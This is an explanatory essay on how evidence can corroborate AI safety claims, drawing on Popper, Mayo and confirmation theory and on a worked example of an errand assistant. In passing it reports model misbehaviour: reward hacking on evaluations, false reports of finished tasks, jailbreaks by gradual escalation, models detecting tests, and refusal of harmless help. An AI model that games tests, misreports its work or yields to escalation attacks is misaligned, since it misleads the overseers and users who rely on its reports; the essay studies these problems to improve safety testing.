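# What evidence can corroborate a safety claim about an AI system

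## What a safety claim is and what it means to corroborate one

A safety claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a statement that the system will not do a given harmful thing, or will do it less often than a stated rate, under stated conditions. "This chatbot will not give anyone working instructions for a nerve agent" is a safety claim. So is "this coding assistant will delete a customer's files in fewer than one session in a million, provided the customer keeps the default settings". These claims are mostly about future behaviour, so whoever decides whether to release the system has to rely on tests.

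In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published advice on designing evals (evaluations), which are prepared tests with a scoring rule. Caroline Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's view that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The company wrote that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evals that somebody built. A good score on a weak test is easy to get. A safety claim is corroborated when it passes a test that it would probably have failed if it were false.

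### Who makes safety claims

Most safety claims come from developers. A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons, but not of novel ones. That judgement directly affects the choice of safeguards. Anthropic released the model with the same expanded biological protections it had applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

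A risk report presents an argument about the combined danger from several models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight claims about misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One claim is that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the models covered by the report, and a direct assessment of their alignment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes.

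Outside evaluators publish measurements of their own. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These measurements become safety claims only when somebody asserts that the rates will hold for work outside the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and keeps control of the findings, though it also does private work for AI laboratories and developed 12 of the benchmarks with the chip maker NVIDIA.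 NVIDIA's own open-weight model had one of the worst results for reward hacking, so the partnership did not visibly improve its score.

Outside checks are still uncommon. Sweta Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that much of the testing stays within the companies that build the models. Keivan Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central result. This was a small pilot with a single coder, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks extends to 27.8%, but independent verification would be uncommon even at that rate.

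Regulators and standards bodies mostly judge claims, or prescribe how companies must document them. Navaie maps a proposed code of evidence onto three existing frameworks: the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the AI risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute. Navaie notes that those who rely on such records use them to authorise deployment, allocate funding or set policy.

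### From training to deployment

Suppose a company wants an assistant that runs errands online. It will book tables, order repairs and file forms.

The company starts by training a model, which means adjusting its numerical settings until its output fits a large body of examples. The model predicts the next word in a text, and a procedure adjusts the settings to make the right word more likely. After enough of these adjustments, the model continues "We have booked your table for" with a plausible time.

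Safety fine-tuning is a later and much shorter round of training, aimed at reducing unwanted behaviour. For example, a model might fail to book a table because the restaurant's site is down. Raters compare the reply "All done!" with the reply "The site was down, so I have not booked anything", and the training makes replies like the honest one more likely.

For an evaluation, the company prepares 500 errands, makes the booking page fail in half of them, and counts how often the assistant reports success anyway. An audit is a structured search for unwanted behaviour in a trained system, by its developer or an outsider, and need not follow a preset list of tests. An auditor might notice that the assistant makes false reports when a user asks for twelve errands at once, and investigate further.

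Deployment is release to users. Once an assistant is deployed, a man might ask it to renew his mother's parking permit ten minutes before it expires, on a town website that nobody at the company has seen.

In practice, developers go back and forth between these stages. Kumari describes companies using in-house evaluations during development to find weaknesses and make changes before release. If the assistant does badly on the 500 errands, the company fine-tunes it again and reruns them. A good score on the second run, unlike one on the first, comes after fine-tuning prompted by a bad result on the same errands.

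### Why the absence of harm is hard to show

A developer can show that a model translates Finnish by producing some good translations, but showing that it will not lie about a booking requires evidence that something is absent. Navaie counts this as one of two differences between safety research and mainstream AI research. The other is that safety research has to bound the worst case, while mainstream research improves the average. On this view, a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that went wrong, because the safety claim has to rule out those cases.

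The absence has to hold over inputs that nobody can list. If users could choose from only 1,000 messages at each turn, there would be a million billion possible five-turn conversations, and real users face no such limit. Anthropic warned, in the post that Ryan reports, that people extract harmful information by gradual escalation, so a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system.

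Other industries face some of these problems and still certify their products. Commercial aviation works to a design target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie uses that figure only as an analogy, because AI developers lack the records of past failure rates, well-defined ways of failing, and stable conditions from year to year that make such a number meaningful. They also cannot ethically run a system until it causes a catastrophe just to find its limit. Clinical trials are a closer comparison because they cannot cover every patient either, yet structured standards of evidence have made claims about treatments more reliable.

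The practical trouble has a logical basis. "This assistant never reports a booking that it did not make" has the same form as "all swans are white". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the swan example to explain the asymmetry between proving and refuting such a claim: a thousand white swans do not prove it, but a single black one can refute it. The asymmetry is reversed for a claim that something exists. Finding one unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but no failed search could refute the claim, since a unicorn might be somewhere else.

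This difference affects how to read a system card. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic writes of Opus 5.5 that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". This describes the result of a search, and it would remain true of that search even if somebody found such a jailbreak the next morning. The discovery would, however, refute the stronger claim that no such jailbreak exists. A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. A safety claim needs to be falsifiable as a claim about the system's behaviour, not merely as a claim about what its testers have seen so far.

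Refuting a claim is seldom as simple as the swan example suggests. One false report does not refute a claimed rate of "fewer than 1 in 10,000"; that takes more false reports than the rate would plausibly produce. This is why the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) remarks in *Severe Testing* that falsification is nearly always statistical. An apparent failure can also be a mistake in the test, for example if the booking went through but the checker looked at the wrong calendar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper allowed for this and held that, in practice, a single conflicting observation is never enough to discard a theory.

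### Confirmation and corroboration

Karl Popper came to these questions through a puzzle about psychology. In his lecture *Science* (1957), he recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in Vienna in 1919. The case did not seem to Popper to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, but Adler immediately used the theory to explain it, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler presumably now counted this case as part of that experience.

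Popper was troubled that no behaviour could have counted against Adler's theory. In his example, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian can attribute both acts to inferiority feelings, because the murderer needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the rescuer that he dared to attempt a rescue. Freud's theory could explain both acts just as easily. Admirers saw this constant fit as a strength, but Popper came to see it as the weakness of both theories.

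Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars near the sun should appear slightly out of place in photographs taken during an eclipse. If Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition had found no shift, the theory would have been refuted. The size of the shift also mattered because, as Popper concedes in a footnote, classical physics could account for about half of it with a suitable assumption about light. He concluded that a good theory forbids certain events, and that agreement with observation should count in its favor only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that follows from the theory and would be unlikely to come true if the theory were false.

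A safety claim can end up like Adler's theory without anyone intending it. Suppose the developer of the errand assistant claims it is "fundamentally honest". When the assistant admits a failed booking, the developer credits its honesty. When it reports a booking it never made, the developer says it misunderstood the task. No reply now counts against the claim. The developer may be right that the assistant misunderstood. Popper accepted this kind of explanation if it led to new predictions that could fail, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with the example of Uranus. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They worked out where to look and found Neptune in 1846. If the assistant only misunderstood, clearer instructions should stop the false reports, and the developer can test that.

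Popper also wanted the criteria for refutation fixed in advance, and readers of system cards have begun to ask for the same. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel biological weapons. But the scores had risen, and he asked what higher scores would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, an outsider cannot tell whether any test result could have contradicted the company's conclusion.

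Confirmation is a much weaker standard than Popper's. According to Patrick Maher's *Confirmation Theory*, many theorists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, even slightly. An older account counts any instance that fits a general law as confirming it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) describes the best-known odd result of this account, which is that a green apple confirms that all ravens are black. The law is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", and the apple fits that version. By the same reasoning, the claim that an assistant refuses every request for help with a weapon is confirmed each time it answers a question about the weather, because that is a request it did not refuse and that had nothing to do with weapons. A developer could therefore collect a million confirming instances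 in an afternoon.

A claim is corroborated when it passes a test it was in danger of failing. Popper held that passing such a test gives no reason to think a theory true, or even probably true. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that corroboration then concerns only past performance and gives nobody a reason to use the theory for prediction. This objection is decisive for safety claims, because the purpose of testing a system before release is to learn about its behaviour afterwards. What remains usable is Popper's requirement that the claim be in danger of failing the test, which people who disagree about probability can share. A Bayesian, who expresses degrees of belief as probabilities, asks how much more probable the result makes the claim. An error statistician, such as Mayo, asks how likely the test was to expose the claim if it were false.

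A claim can be probable without being well tested. It is extremely probable that a pocket calculator will not try to deceive its owner, for example, but hardly anybody has tested this. Mayo (2019), in an earlier talk also titled *Severe Testing*, traces many disputes over statistical reform to the difference between well-tested claims and probable ones.

For the errand assistant, the difficulty takes two forms. In the first, the assistant scores poorly, the company fine-tunes it on the same 500 errands, and it then passes all of them. Does agreement with data support a claim if the developer has already used those data to train the system, correct it or choose the claim's wording? In the second, the company writes 500 new errands but leaves every booking page in working order, so even an assistant prone to false reports would have had almost no occasion to make one. What risk of failing must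 a claim face, before anyone knows the result, for a pass to support it?

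## Wording the claim so that a test could refute it

A test can refute a claim only if the claim rules something out. "The model is safe" rules out nothing in particular, and "our assistant is honest" is hardly better. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates criteria, which a tester can measure directly, from constructs, which are too abstract for that. Accuracy in arithmetic is a criterion, while intelligence and honesty are constructs. The company with the errand assistant therefore makes a claim about something it can count. It claims that, in ordinary use over the three months after release, the assistant will falsely say it has finished a task in fewer than 1 reply in 10,000.

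### Fixing the terms

If the company claimed that the assistant never lies, it could excuse a false reply as a misunderstanding, because nobody can reliably determine what a model intended. The company therefore counts any reply that presents a task as finished when the records show that it was not. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar target in the tests for the GPT-6.2 models, which cover whether a model conceals or misrepresents an obstacle that kept it from completing a task. The company also needs to decide in advance how to treat borderline cases. It can reasonably leave out a reply if the restaurant's own site displayed a confirmation and then lost the booking, but it should count one if the assistant booked the wrong evening and reported success.

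"Ordinary use" leaves the most room for excuses. If a customer asks for twelve errands at once and gets a false report, the company could say the customer was using the product in an unusual way, and it could make the same excuse about any customer. It needs to define the population of uses beforehand as all replies to customers in the released app, on default settings, including customers who are confused or trying to trip the assistant up. The count should exclude the company's own staff. OpenAI warns that its internal usage reflects its researchers' workflows, so findings from it may not hold elsewhere.

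A model's settings can change its test results substantially. Cisco, which sells security products, ran the same multi-turn attacks against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and then on. The attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. Cisco has an interest in reporting alarming figures, but this comparison is within a single model. A claim about "Grok 4.1 Fast" that omitted the reasoning setting could have rested on either figure.

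A rate needs a denominator. If only 1 reply in 20 reports finished work, then 1 false report per 10,000 replies is 1 per 500 reports of finished work. The company could also lower the per-reply rate by making the assistant send more progress updates, which would add replies without making any of them more honest. If each conversation has 50 replies and false reports are scattered at random, about 1 conversation in 200 would contain one. Any of these denominators is legitimate if the company chooses it before seeing the results.

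Because the claim specifies three months, the company can't dismiss bad results in the spring as early problems and ask everyone to wait for the summer. But if the company replaces the model in week five, it could say that the claim was about the old one. The simplest remedy is to make the claim cover whatever version is running in the app.

The measuring procedure is easy to leave out of the claim because it looks like a technicality. Nobody can read millions of replies, so a second model, the grader, picks out suspicious ones. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool at Anthropic, which has Claude assess its own conversations for misuse. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose a grader for false reports had a detection rate of 78%, meaning that it caught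 78% of the actual false reports, and a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million replies with exactly 100 false reports, it would catch 78 of them and also flag about 10,000 replies that contained none. The raw count would be about 100 times the limit, even though the true number of false reports was exactly at the limit.

The claim has to state that people will check each flagged reply and that the company will correct the total for false reports the grader misses. Without a fixed procedure, the company could dismiss any number of flags as false alarms. If it counted only the cases people confirmed, the total would be too low, and an assistant with 128 false reports in a million would appear to have about 100.

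Finally, the claim should specify what result would refute it, which Zvi found missing from the biological threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but a reader cannot tell whether 20 days, or even 40, would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has a related weakness. It calls various dangers "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "likely to be mitigated", and no event can count against a phrase like "somewhat unlikely" unless it is given a number.

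With these points settled, the claim is longer and duller:

> For 90 days after release, fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies to customers using the app on its default settings will present a task as finished when the records show it is not, whatever version of the model is running. We will draw a million replies at random, have people check every reply that the grader flags, and correct for the grader's known misses. If the estimate reaches 130 false reports, we will withdraw the claim.

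The gap between 100 and 130 allows for chance. How wide it should be depends on the size of the sample.

### How much a pass is worth

A refutable claim can still face a test that almost anything would pass, such as 500 errands on booking pages that all work. Popper proposed a formula for the degree to which a result corroborates a claim:

C = [P(e|h) − P(e)] / [P(e|h) − P(e and h) + P(e)]

Here h is the claim and e is the result. P(e) is the probability of the result before anyone knows whether the claim is true, P(e|h) is its probability if the claim is true, and P(e and h) is the probability that the claim is true and the result occurs. C ranges from −1, when the claim ruled out the result, to just under +1. It is zero when assuming the claim is true does not change the result's probability.

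If a claim has a prior probability P(h) of 0.1 and guarantees a pass if true, then P(e|h) is 1 and P(e and h) is 0.1. When all the booking pages work, nearly every assistant passes, so P(e) might be 0.95, and C is 0.05 / 1.85, or about 0.03. When the pages fail in ways that made most earlier assistants fail the test, a pass is surprising, so P(e) might be 0.15, and C is 0.85 / 1.05, or about 0.81.

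Popper's measure differs sharply from ordinary probability. *Some proposals for the solution of the Carnap-Popper discussion on 'inductive logic'* explains that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap took the degree of confirmation to be the probability of the claim given the evidence. The table compares the two measures and adds a cautious claim whose initial probability was 0.9.

| | P(h) | P(e) | Popper's C | Probability of the claim after the pass | Chance of passing if the claim is false |
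|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold claim, easy test | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Bold claim, hard test | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Cautious claim, hard test | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The bold claim that passed the hard test scores 0.81, though it still has a one in three chance of being false. The cautious claim scores only 0.09, though it is almost certainly true and its test had a nine in ten chance of detecting the error if it were false. Popper wanted bold claims to score higher because he valued informative theories, but someone deciding whether to release an assistant should not want this.

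Philosophers have found deeper problems with the formula. *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2013) argues that the measure cannot apply to universal laws if their logical probability is zero, as Popper held. A claim about one product over 90 days does not have that problem. Sprenger's *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration* (2015) proves that no measure can meet a set of conditions drawn from Popper's account, and concludes that the account is mistaken. In another paper, Sprenger keeps the idea of corroboration and derives two measures of his own. For safety claims, the last column of the table is more useful than C because it describes the test without giving a company a higher score for claiming something improbable, and testers can try to estimate it.

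The American psychologist Paul Meehl applied Popper's point to numerical predictions. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), he observed that a theory of the weather is unimpressive if it predicts only that it will rain some time in April, but would deserve attention if it predicted which days would be wet. He criticized psychologists for habitually predicting only that one group would score higher than another. Two groups almost never score exactly the same, so with precise enough measurement a worthless theory gets the direction right about half the time. Physicists predict a specific value, so better instruments make their tests harder to pass.

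"Our new assistant makes fewer false reports than the old one" is the kind of prediction Meehl disliked. Any two models differ a little, so fine-tuning that did nothing for honesty would still have an even chance of producing that result. A limit of 1 false report in 10,000 replies is better, but how much better depends on the old assistant's rate. It is a risky prediction if that rate was 30 in 10,000, but not if it was 0.5. Predicting a range, such as 0.5 to 1 in 10,000, would be riskier still and would test whether the company understands its system, although customers lose nothing if the true rate falls below the range.

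A bold claim may just be a reckless one. The company could promise 1 false report in 100 million replies with no grounds at all, and Meehl's advice seems to encourage this. Part of the answer is that a bold claim earns credit only after it passes a test. But a company that makes 20 narrow claims, each with a 5% chance of coming true by luck, has a 64% chance of at least one success to advertise. Readers therefore need to see all the claims, including the ones that failed, and the reason for each figure. Customers will also rely on a safety claim while it is still being tested, which is seldom true of a claim in physics.

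### Whether the test measures what the claim is about

A hard test can still lack construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the thing that the claim is about. A questionnaire on extraversion has construct validity if people who score high also behave like extraverts. A small change to a test can easily change what it measures. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then asks again with four cities to choose from. Both questions test geography, but a person who picks Vientiane from the list may not have been able to recall it. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that the results of safety tests can also change with the choice between multiple-choice and open questions, and even with the order of the options.

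Salaudeen and colleagues emphasize the match between test and claim. Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It does not support the claim that the model reasons like a graduate, which would need evidence from other subjects and other kinds of reasoning. GPQA's validity therefore depends on the claim it is used to support.

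*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) applies this to questionnaire-style assessments, a common kind of safety test. These give a language model a short description of a situation and ask what it would do, often with a list of options. In one example quoted in the paper, the model is a babysitter and chooses between exposing a child to something lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds it information, keeps a memory and turns its output into actions. To draw conclusions about an agent from a questionnaire, a tester must assume that the model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold, and that this behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. The paper argues against the first assumption.

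The agent differs from the bare model in four respects. Its input is long and messy, and the important fact may be surrounded by irrelevant material, such as a lunch invitation and a fire safety policy. Its output is a sequence of actions, which it produces without being given a list of options. It gets feedback at every step and adapts. Its internal processing also changes because the scaffold prompts it to plan and stores what it has done.

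A questionnaire for the errand assistant, for example, might include the question "The booking failed. Do you tell the customer, or say that the table is booked?" Almost any model will choose to tell the customer. In use, nobody tells the assistant that the booking failed. Thirty steps into a job, a page stops loading, and the assistant has to work out what happened. Many false reports would come from mistakes in working this out, which the questionnaire doesn't test because it states that the booking failed.

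The evidence for this argument is uneven. Some of it concerns capability (what a system can do), whereas a safety claim of this kind concerns propensity (what it tends to do). Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a scaffold by Yao and colleagues that raised success at a number puzzle from about 7% to up to 74%. This shows that scaffolds change performance, but it is little evidence about honesty. Andriushchenko and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried out the same requests as agents, without a jailbreak. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard training on human ratings made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also stress that models change their answers after trivial changes of wording, but this problem affects tests of agents too.

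Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question still open. They allow that a questionnaire may be valid for narrow risks in chat. For agents, they want users of a questionnaire to show that it works, for instance by checking that it catches models deliberately trained to misbehave. It seems right to put the burden of proof on those users. OpenAI found that models that did better on one of its evaluations also tended to do better in production, which gives some support to artificial tests. But that evaluation was not a questionnaire, and the finding is about how the models ranked. Some of them respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. The test therefore gave the wrong rate for those models, and a company needs the right rate to support a claim such as "fewer than 1 in 10,000".

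In November 2026, Anthropic criticized tests that send one prompt and count refusals. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. A refusal rate can miss this. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores perfectly but leaves a person in crisis without help. A refusal rate can also miss gradual escalation. The newspaper Business Standard cites Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam, step by step, as an attempt to find a recently widowed relative a financially secure partner, so that each question looks harmless. Anthropic therefore has one model play the user, lets the conversation develop, and fails the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate.

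The criticism is sound for broad claims but weaker for narrow ones. If a developer claims only that a model refuses direct requests for nerve-agent recipes, then counting how often it refuses them is the right test. Single-prompt tests also take few resources and are easy to repeat, and one of Anthropic's own system cards reports them alongside tests over several turns. The industry has taken up part of the advice. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, and includes a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The company motivates the index with recent incidents in which models caused harmful side effects while pursuing their goals, which is a different problem from answering harmful requests. It calls the index a first step.

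The point about suicide also applies to the errand assistant. If it ended every job with "I cannot be sure whether this worked", it would never make a false report, but it would be useless. The company should also count the jobs that the assistant finished but did not report as finished, and publish that number next to the figure for false reports.

### Claims that outsiders cannot refute

A company can word a claim well and still keep outsiders from checking it. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that reports of language models reasoning like people or discovering new science fail Popper's requirement, for several reasons. Outsiders cannot search the training data to see whether a "discovery" was already in it. Developers keep updating the models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the experiment. The reports usually omit the transcripts, which would show how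 much the human contributed. They also leave out the failed attempts and any comparison with what the same researchers would have achieved without the model. Mossel wants the training code, searchable data, model and full transcripts made public.

Mossel's own examples suggest that "cannot be refuted" is too strong. DeepMind announced in 2022 that its AlphaTensor system had found new algorithms for matrix multiplication, and Kauers and Moosbauer then showed that standard search methods could find some of them. Critics also narrowed the claim that another system, GNoME, had discovered 2.2 million new crystal structures. Mossel does document that outsiders often lack the means to challenge such claims and have to wait for a specialist with time to spare.

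Some of his faults apply fully to safety claims. An unannounced update makes it impossible to tell which system a test result describes. Unreported failures are worse here than in mathematics, because a developer that runs ten evaluations and publishes the best three has hidden the results that would refute its claim. Outsiders also need transcripts to judge whether the grader was right to call a report false.

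Secret training data is a problem for tests before release, since the assistant may have practised on the test items. It does not affect the count after release, because whether a customer has a table does not depend on the training data. The missing comparison matters only if the company makes a claim about causes, such as "our new training method halved false reports". Testing that claim would require a version of the assistant trained without the method. An outside checker could test the example claim about bookings without the company publishing the model, using the version history, a random sample of replies, the booking records and the grading rules.

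### Listing the assumptions before the test

Before release the company has no customers, so it relies on its 500 errands, in half of which the booking page fails. Suppose the assistant makes a false report in 2 of those 250 failures, or 0.8%. Whether this agrees with the claim depends on how often tasks fail in ordinary use. If 1 reply in 200 follows a failed task, the expected rate is 1 false report in 25,000 replies, well below the limit. If 1 reply in 50 does, the expected rate is 1 in 6,250, which is above the limit and counts against the claim. The frequency of failed tasks is an auxiliary assumption, meaning something other than the claim that must hold for the result to bear on it. If the company chose this frequency after seeing the result, it could pick one that gave the verdict it wanted.

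Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to publish such assumptions, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. Three of the assumptions they discuss concern the dangerous capabilities of existing models. The first is that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. The second is that a model that fails the test tasks could not do the dangerous tasks they stand in for. The third is that the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability, for example by trying every available improvement. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. They doubt that developers can do so for systems acting on their own, which might find a route to harm that no human considered.

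For the errand assistant, the list might look like this.

| Assumption | Check before the test | Effect if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reply in 200 follows a failed task | Count failures in a small trial with customers | More failures mean more false reports than the test predicts |
| The broken pages resemble those that customers meet | Compare them with failures logged in the trial | The prediction may err in either direction |
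| Bookings stand in for repairs and forms | Run a smaller test on each | An entire kind of false report may go unseen |
| The grader catches 78% of false reports | Run it on replies already known to be false | A lower figure hides false reports |
| The records show whether the task was done | Telephone a sample of restaurants | Honest replies may count as false, and false ones as honest |
| The assistant behaves in the test as it does in use | Compare test replies with replies in the trial | A good result may be true only of the test |

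Barnett and Thiergart would go further and halt development when a developer cannot justify its assumptions. They say many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified well, so a regulator who applied the rule literally would stop a good deal of work. One can still support listing the assumptions without supporting the halt, because stating even an unjustified assumption shows readers where the argument could fail.

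No list of possible explanations for a bad result will be complete. The company may blame a cause it never listed, and it may be right. It should then test that cause separately, as the astronomers did with Uranus. If the company gives its list to an outsider before the test, as researchers do when they preregister a study, readers can see which explanations it added after the result.

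## Whether success on the training data supports the claim

The company fine-tunes its assistant on the 500 errands, runs them again and finds no false reports. Somebody will want to offer this as evidence that the assistant makes fewer than 1 false report in 10,000 replies. The obvious objection is that the company trained the assistant to pass. But a claim can rest on the data that suggested it, as when someone measures a desk and then states its width. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about when evidence that shaped a theory can also support it.

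### Prediction and accommodation

Accommodation means fitting a claim or a system to data already in hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes an early dispute about it between William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell thought that a theory that predicted a surprising result had to be true, because it could not have done so by chance. Mill replied that such successes impress the "ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes later explained that prediction seems to matter because someone who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it. The theory's extra support comes from that reason and not from the timing, so a lucky guess gets no extra support.

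Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, imagine three scientists. The first makes a prediction and tests it successfully. The second collects evidence and alters her theory to fit it. The third does the same in secret, then announces a "prediction" and repeats the experiment in public. Most people feel that the third scientist has cheated. If prediction carried no extra weight, her lie would make no difference to how well the evidence supports her theory. A developer would be in her position if it trained the assistant on the 500 errands and then invited journalists to watch it pass them.

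Popper, and later Imre Lakatos, counted evidence as a prediction only if nobody knew of it when the scientist built the theory. This standard, called temporal novelty, excludes too much. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit slowly turns in a way that Newton's theory could not fully explain. General relativity explained it, but gets no credit under this standard because the observation was old. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed asking instead how the scientist had arrived at the theory, and John Worrall developed the idea. Evidence is use-novel if it played no part in building the theory, even if it was already known.

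It can be hard to find out which data played a part in forming a claim. Mercury's orbit is the standard example of use-novel evidence, but *Objectivity in confirmation* (Votsis, 2013) mentions two letters in which Einstein wrote that he had used it to choose between versions of his theory. AI developers could do better than historians, because they can log which data they used to train the model, to select it and to word the claim. The date of a test item can't replace such a log. A file of customer requests from 2019 is still use-novel if nobody has used it for any of these purposes, and the company may already have trained on errands written last week.

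### Can used data support a theory?

Ronald Giere argued that facts used to build a hypothesis cannot support it, because they had no chance of refuting it. Colin Howson answered with the example of an urn that holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws a large number of tickets, putting each one back, and finds that 30% of them are black. She then proposes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support her hypothesis very well, even though she built it from them.

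According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mayo found an ambiguity in Giere's argument. Suppose a teacher works out the average of a class's exam scores. The result is sure to fit the scores, whatever they are, but it would not fit them if it were false. The claim about the average has therefore passed a very severe test, although the teacher took it straight from the data.

The company's clean score on the 500 errands is good evidence that the assistant now handles those errands. It is weak evidence that the assistant has stopped making false reports to customers, because fine-tuning would very probably have produced the same score even if the false reports had continued.

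Worrall reached a similar conclusion from the way scientists build theories. The core of a theory leaves some details open, and scientists use data to fill them in. The wave theory of light holds that light is a wave but does not give the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. An experimenter can pass that light through two slits, measure the pattern of bright and dark bands and calculate the wavelength. The bands then support the specific theory, which includes the wavelength, but only for someone who already accepts that light is a wave, so they do not support the core. If the theory with that wavelength also correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, that result supports both the specific theory and the core.

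In a trained model, the details that the data fill in are the numerical settings, possibly billions of them. The core is the assumption that an assistant trained in this way to be honest about some errands will be honest about others. Success on the 500 errands supports the claim about customers only for someone who already accepts that assumption, and it gives them no reason to accept it. That reason has to come from errands that were not used in training.

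Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober raise a more statistical worry, overfitting. Measurements contain random errors. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point on a graph, errors included, and will then predict new points badly. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike corrected for this by taking the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting curve of a given type assigns to the data, and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. If a curve with 2 parameters scores −100 before the correction and one with 12 scores −95, the corrected scores are −102 and −107. The simpler curve should predict better, although it fits the existing data worse.

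Hitchcock and Sober conclude that prediction matters only sometimes. People who cannot compute both corrected scores can treat a successful prediction as a sign that the scientist did not overfit, but if they had the scores, they would not need to know which scientist saw the data first. Hitchcock and Sober also see nothing wrong with accommodation in simple cases. In their example, which Douglas and Magnus repeat, a woman measures her desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide.

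Readers of system cards usually cannot compute the scores. They seldom know how a developer trained its model, and even if they did, counting parameters would not help much, because language models with billions of parameters can still do well on new text. A successful prediction is more useful to these readers than to someone who could inspect everything.

Prediction can also show that a method is reliable. Maher imagines someone who correctly predicts 99 coin tosses and then says that the next will be heads. Most people would bet on heads, but not if the same person had watched the 99 tosses and recited the results before adding "heads". The successful predictions suggest that the person has some way of knowing how the coin will fall. Similarly, a developer that has repeatedly and correctly predicted how its models would behave on tasks outside the training data has given some evidence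 that its way of predicting is reliable, which no number of successes on the training data could provide.

### An advantage of accommodation

Forming a hypothesis after collecting the data does have an advantage, because the scientist has no hypothesis to protect while collecting. Dellsén, in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that a scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to make the data fit it. In his fraudulent study linking a vaccine to autism, Andrew Wakefield left out and altered data that did not suit his hypothesis. The motive can also bias scientists unintentionally. In 1903 René Blondlot believed that he had seen a new kind of radiation, and more than 40 other French scientists reported seeing it too, though it does not exist.

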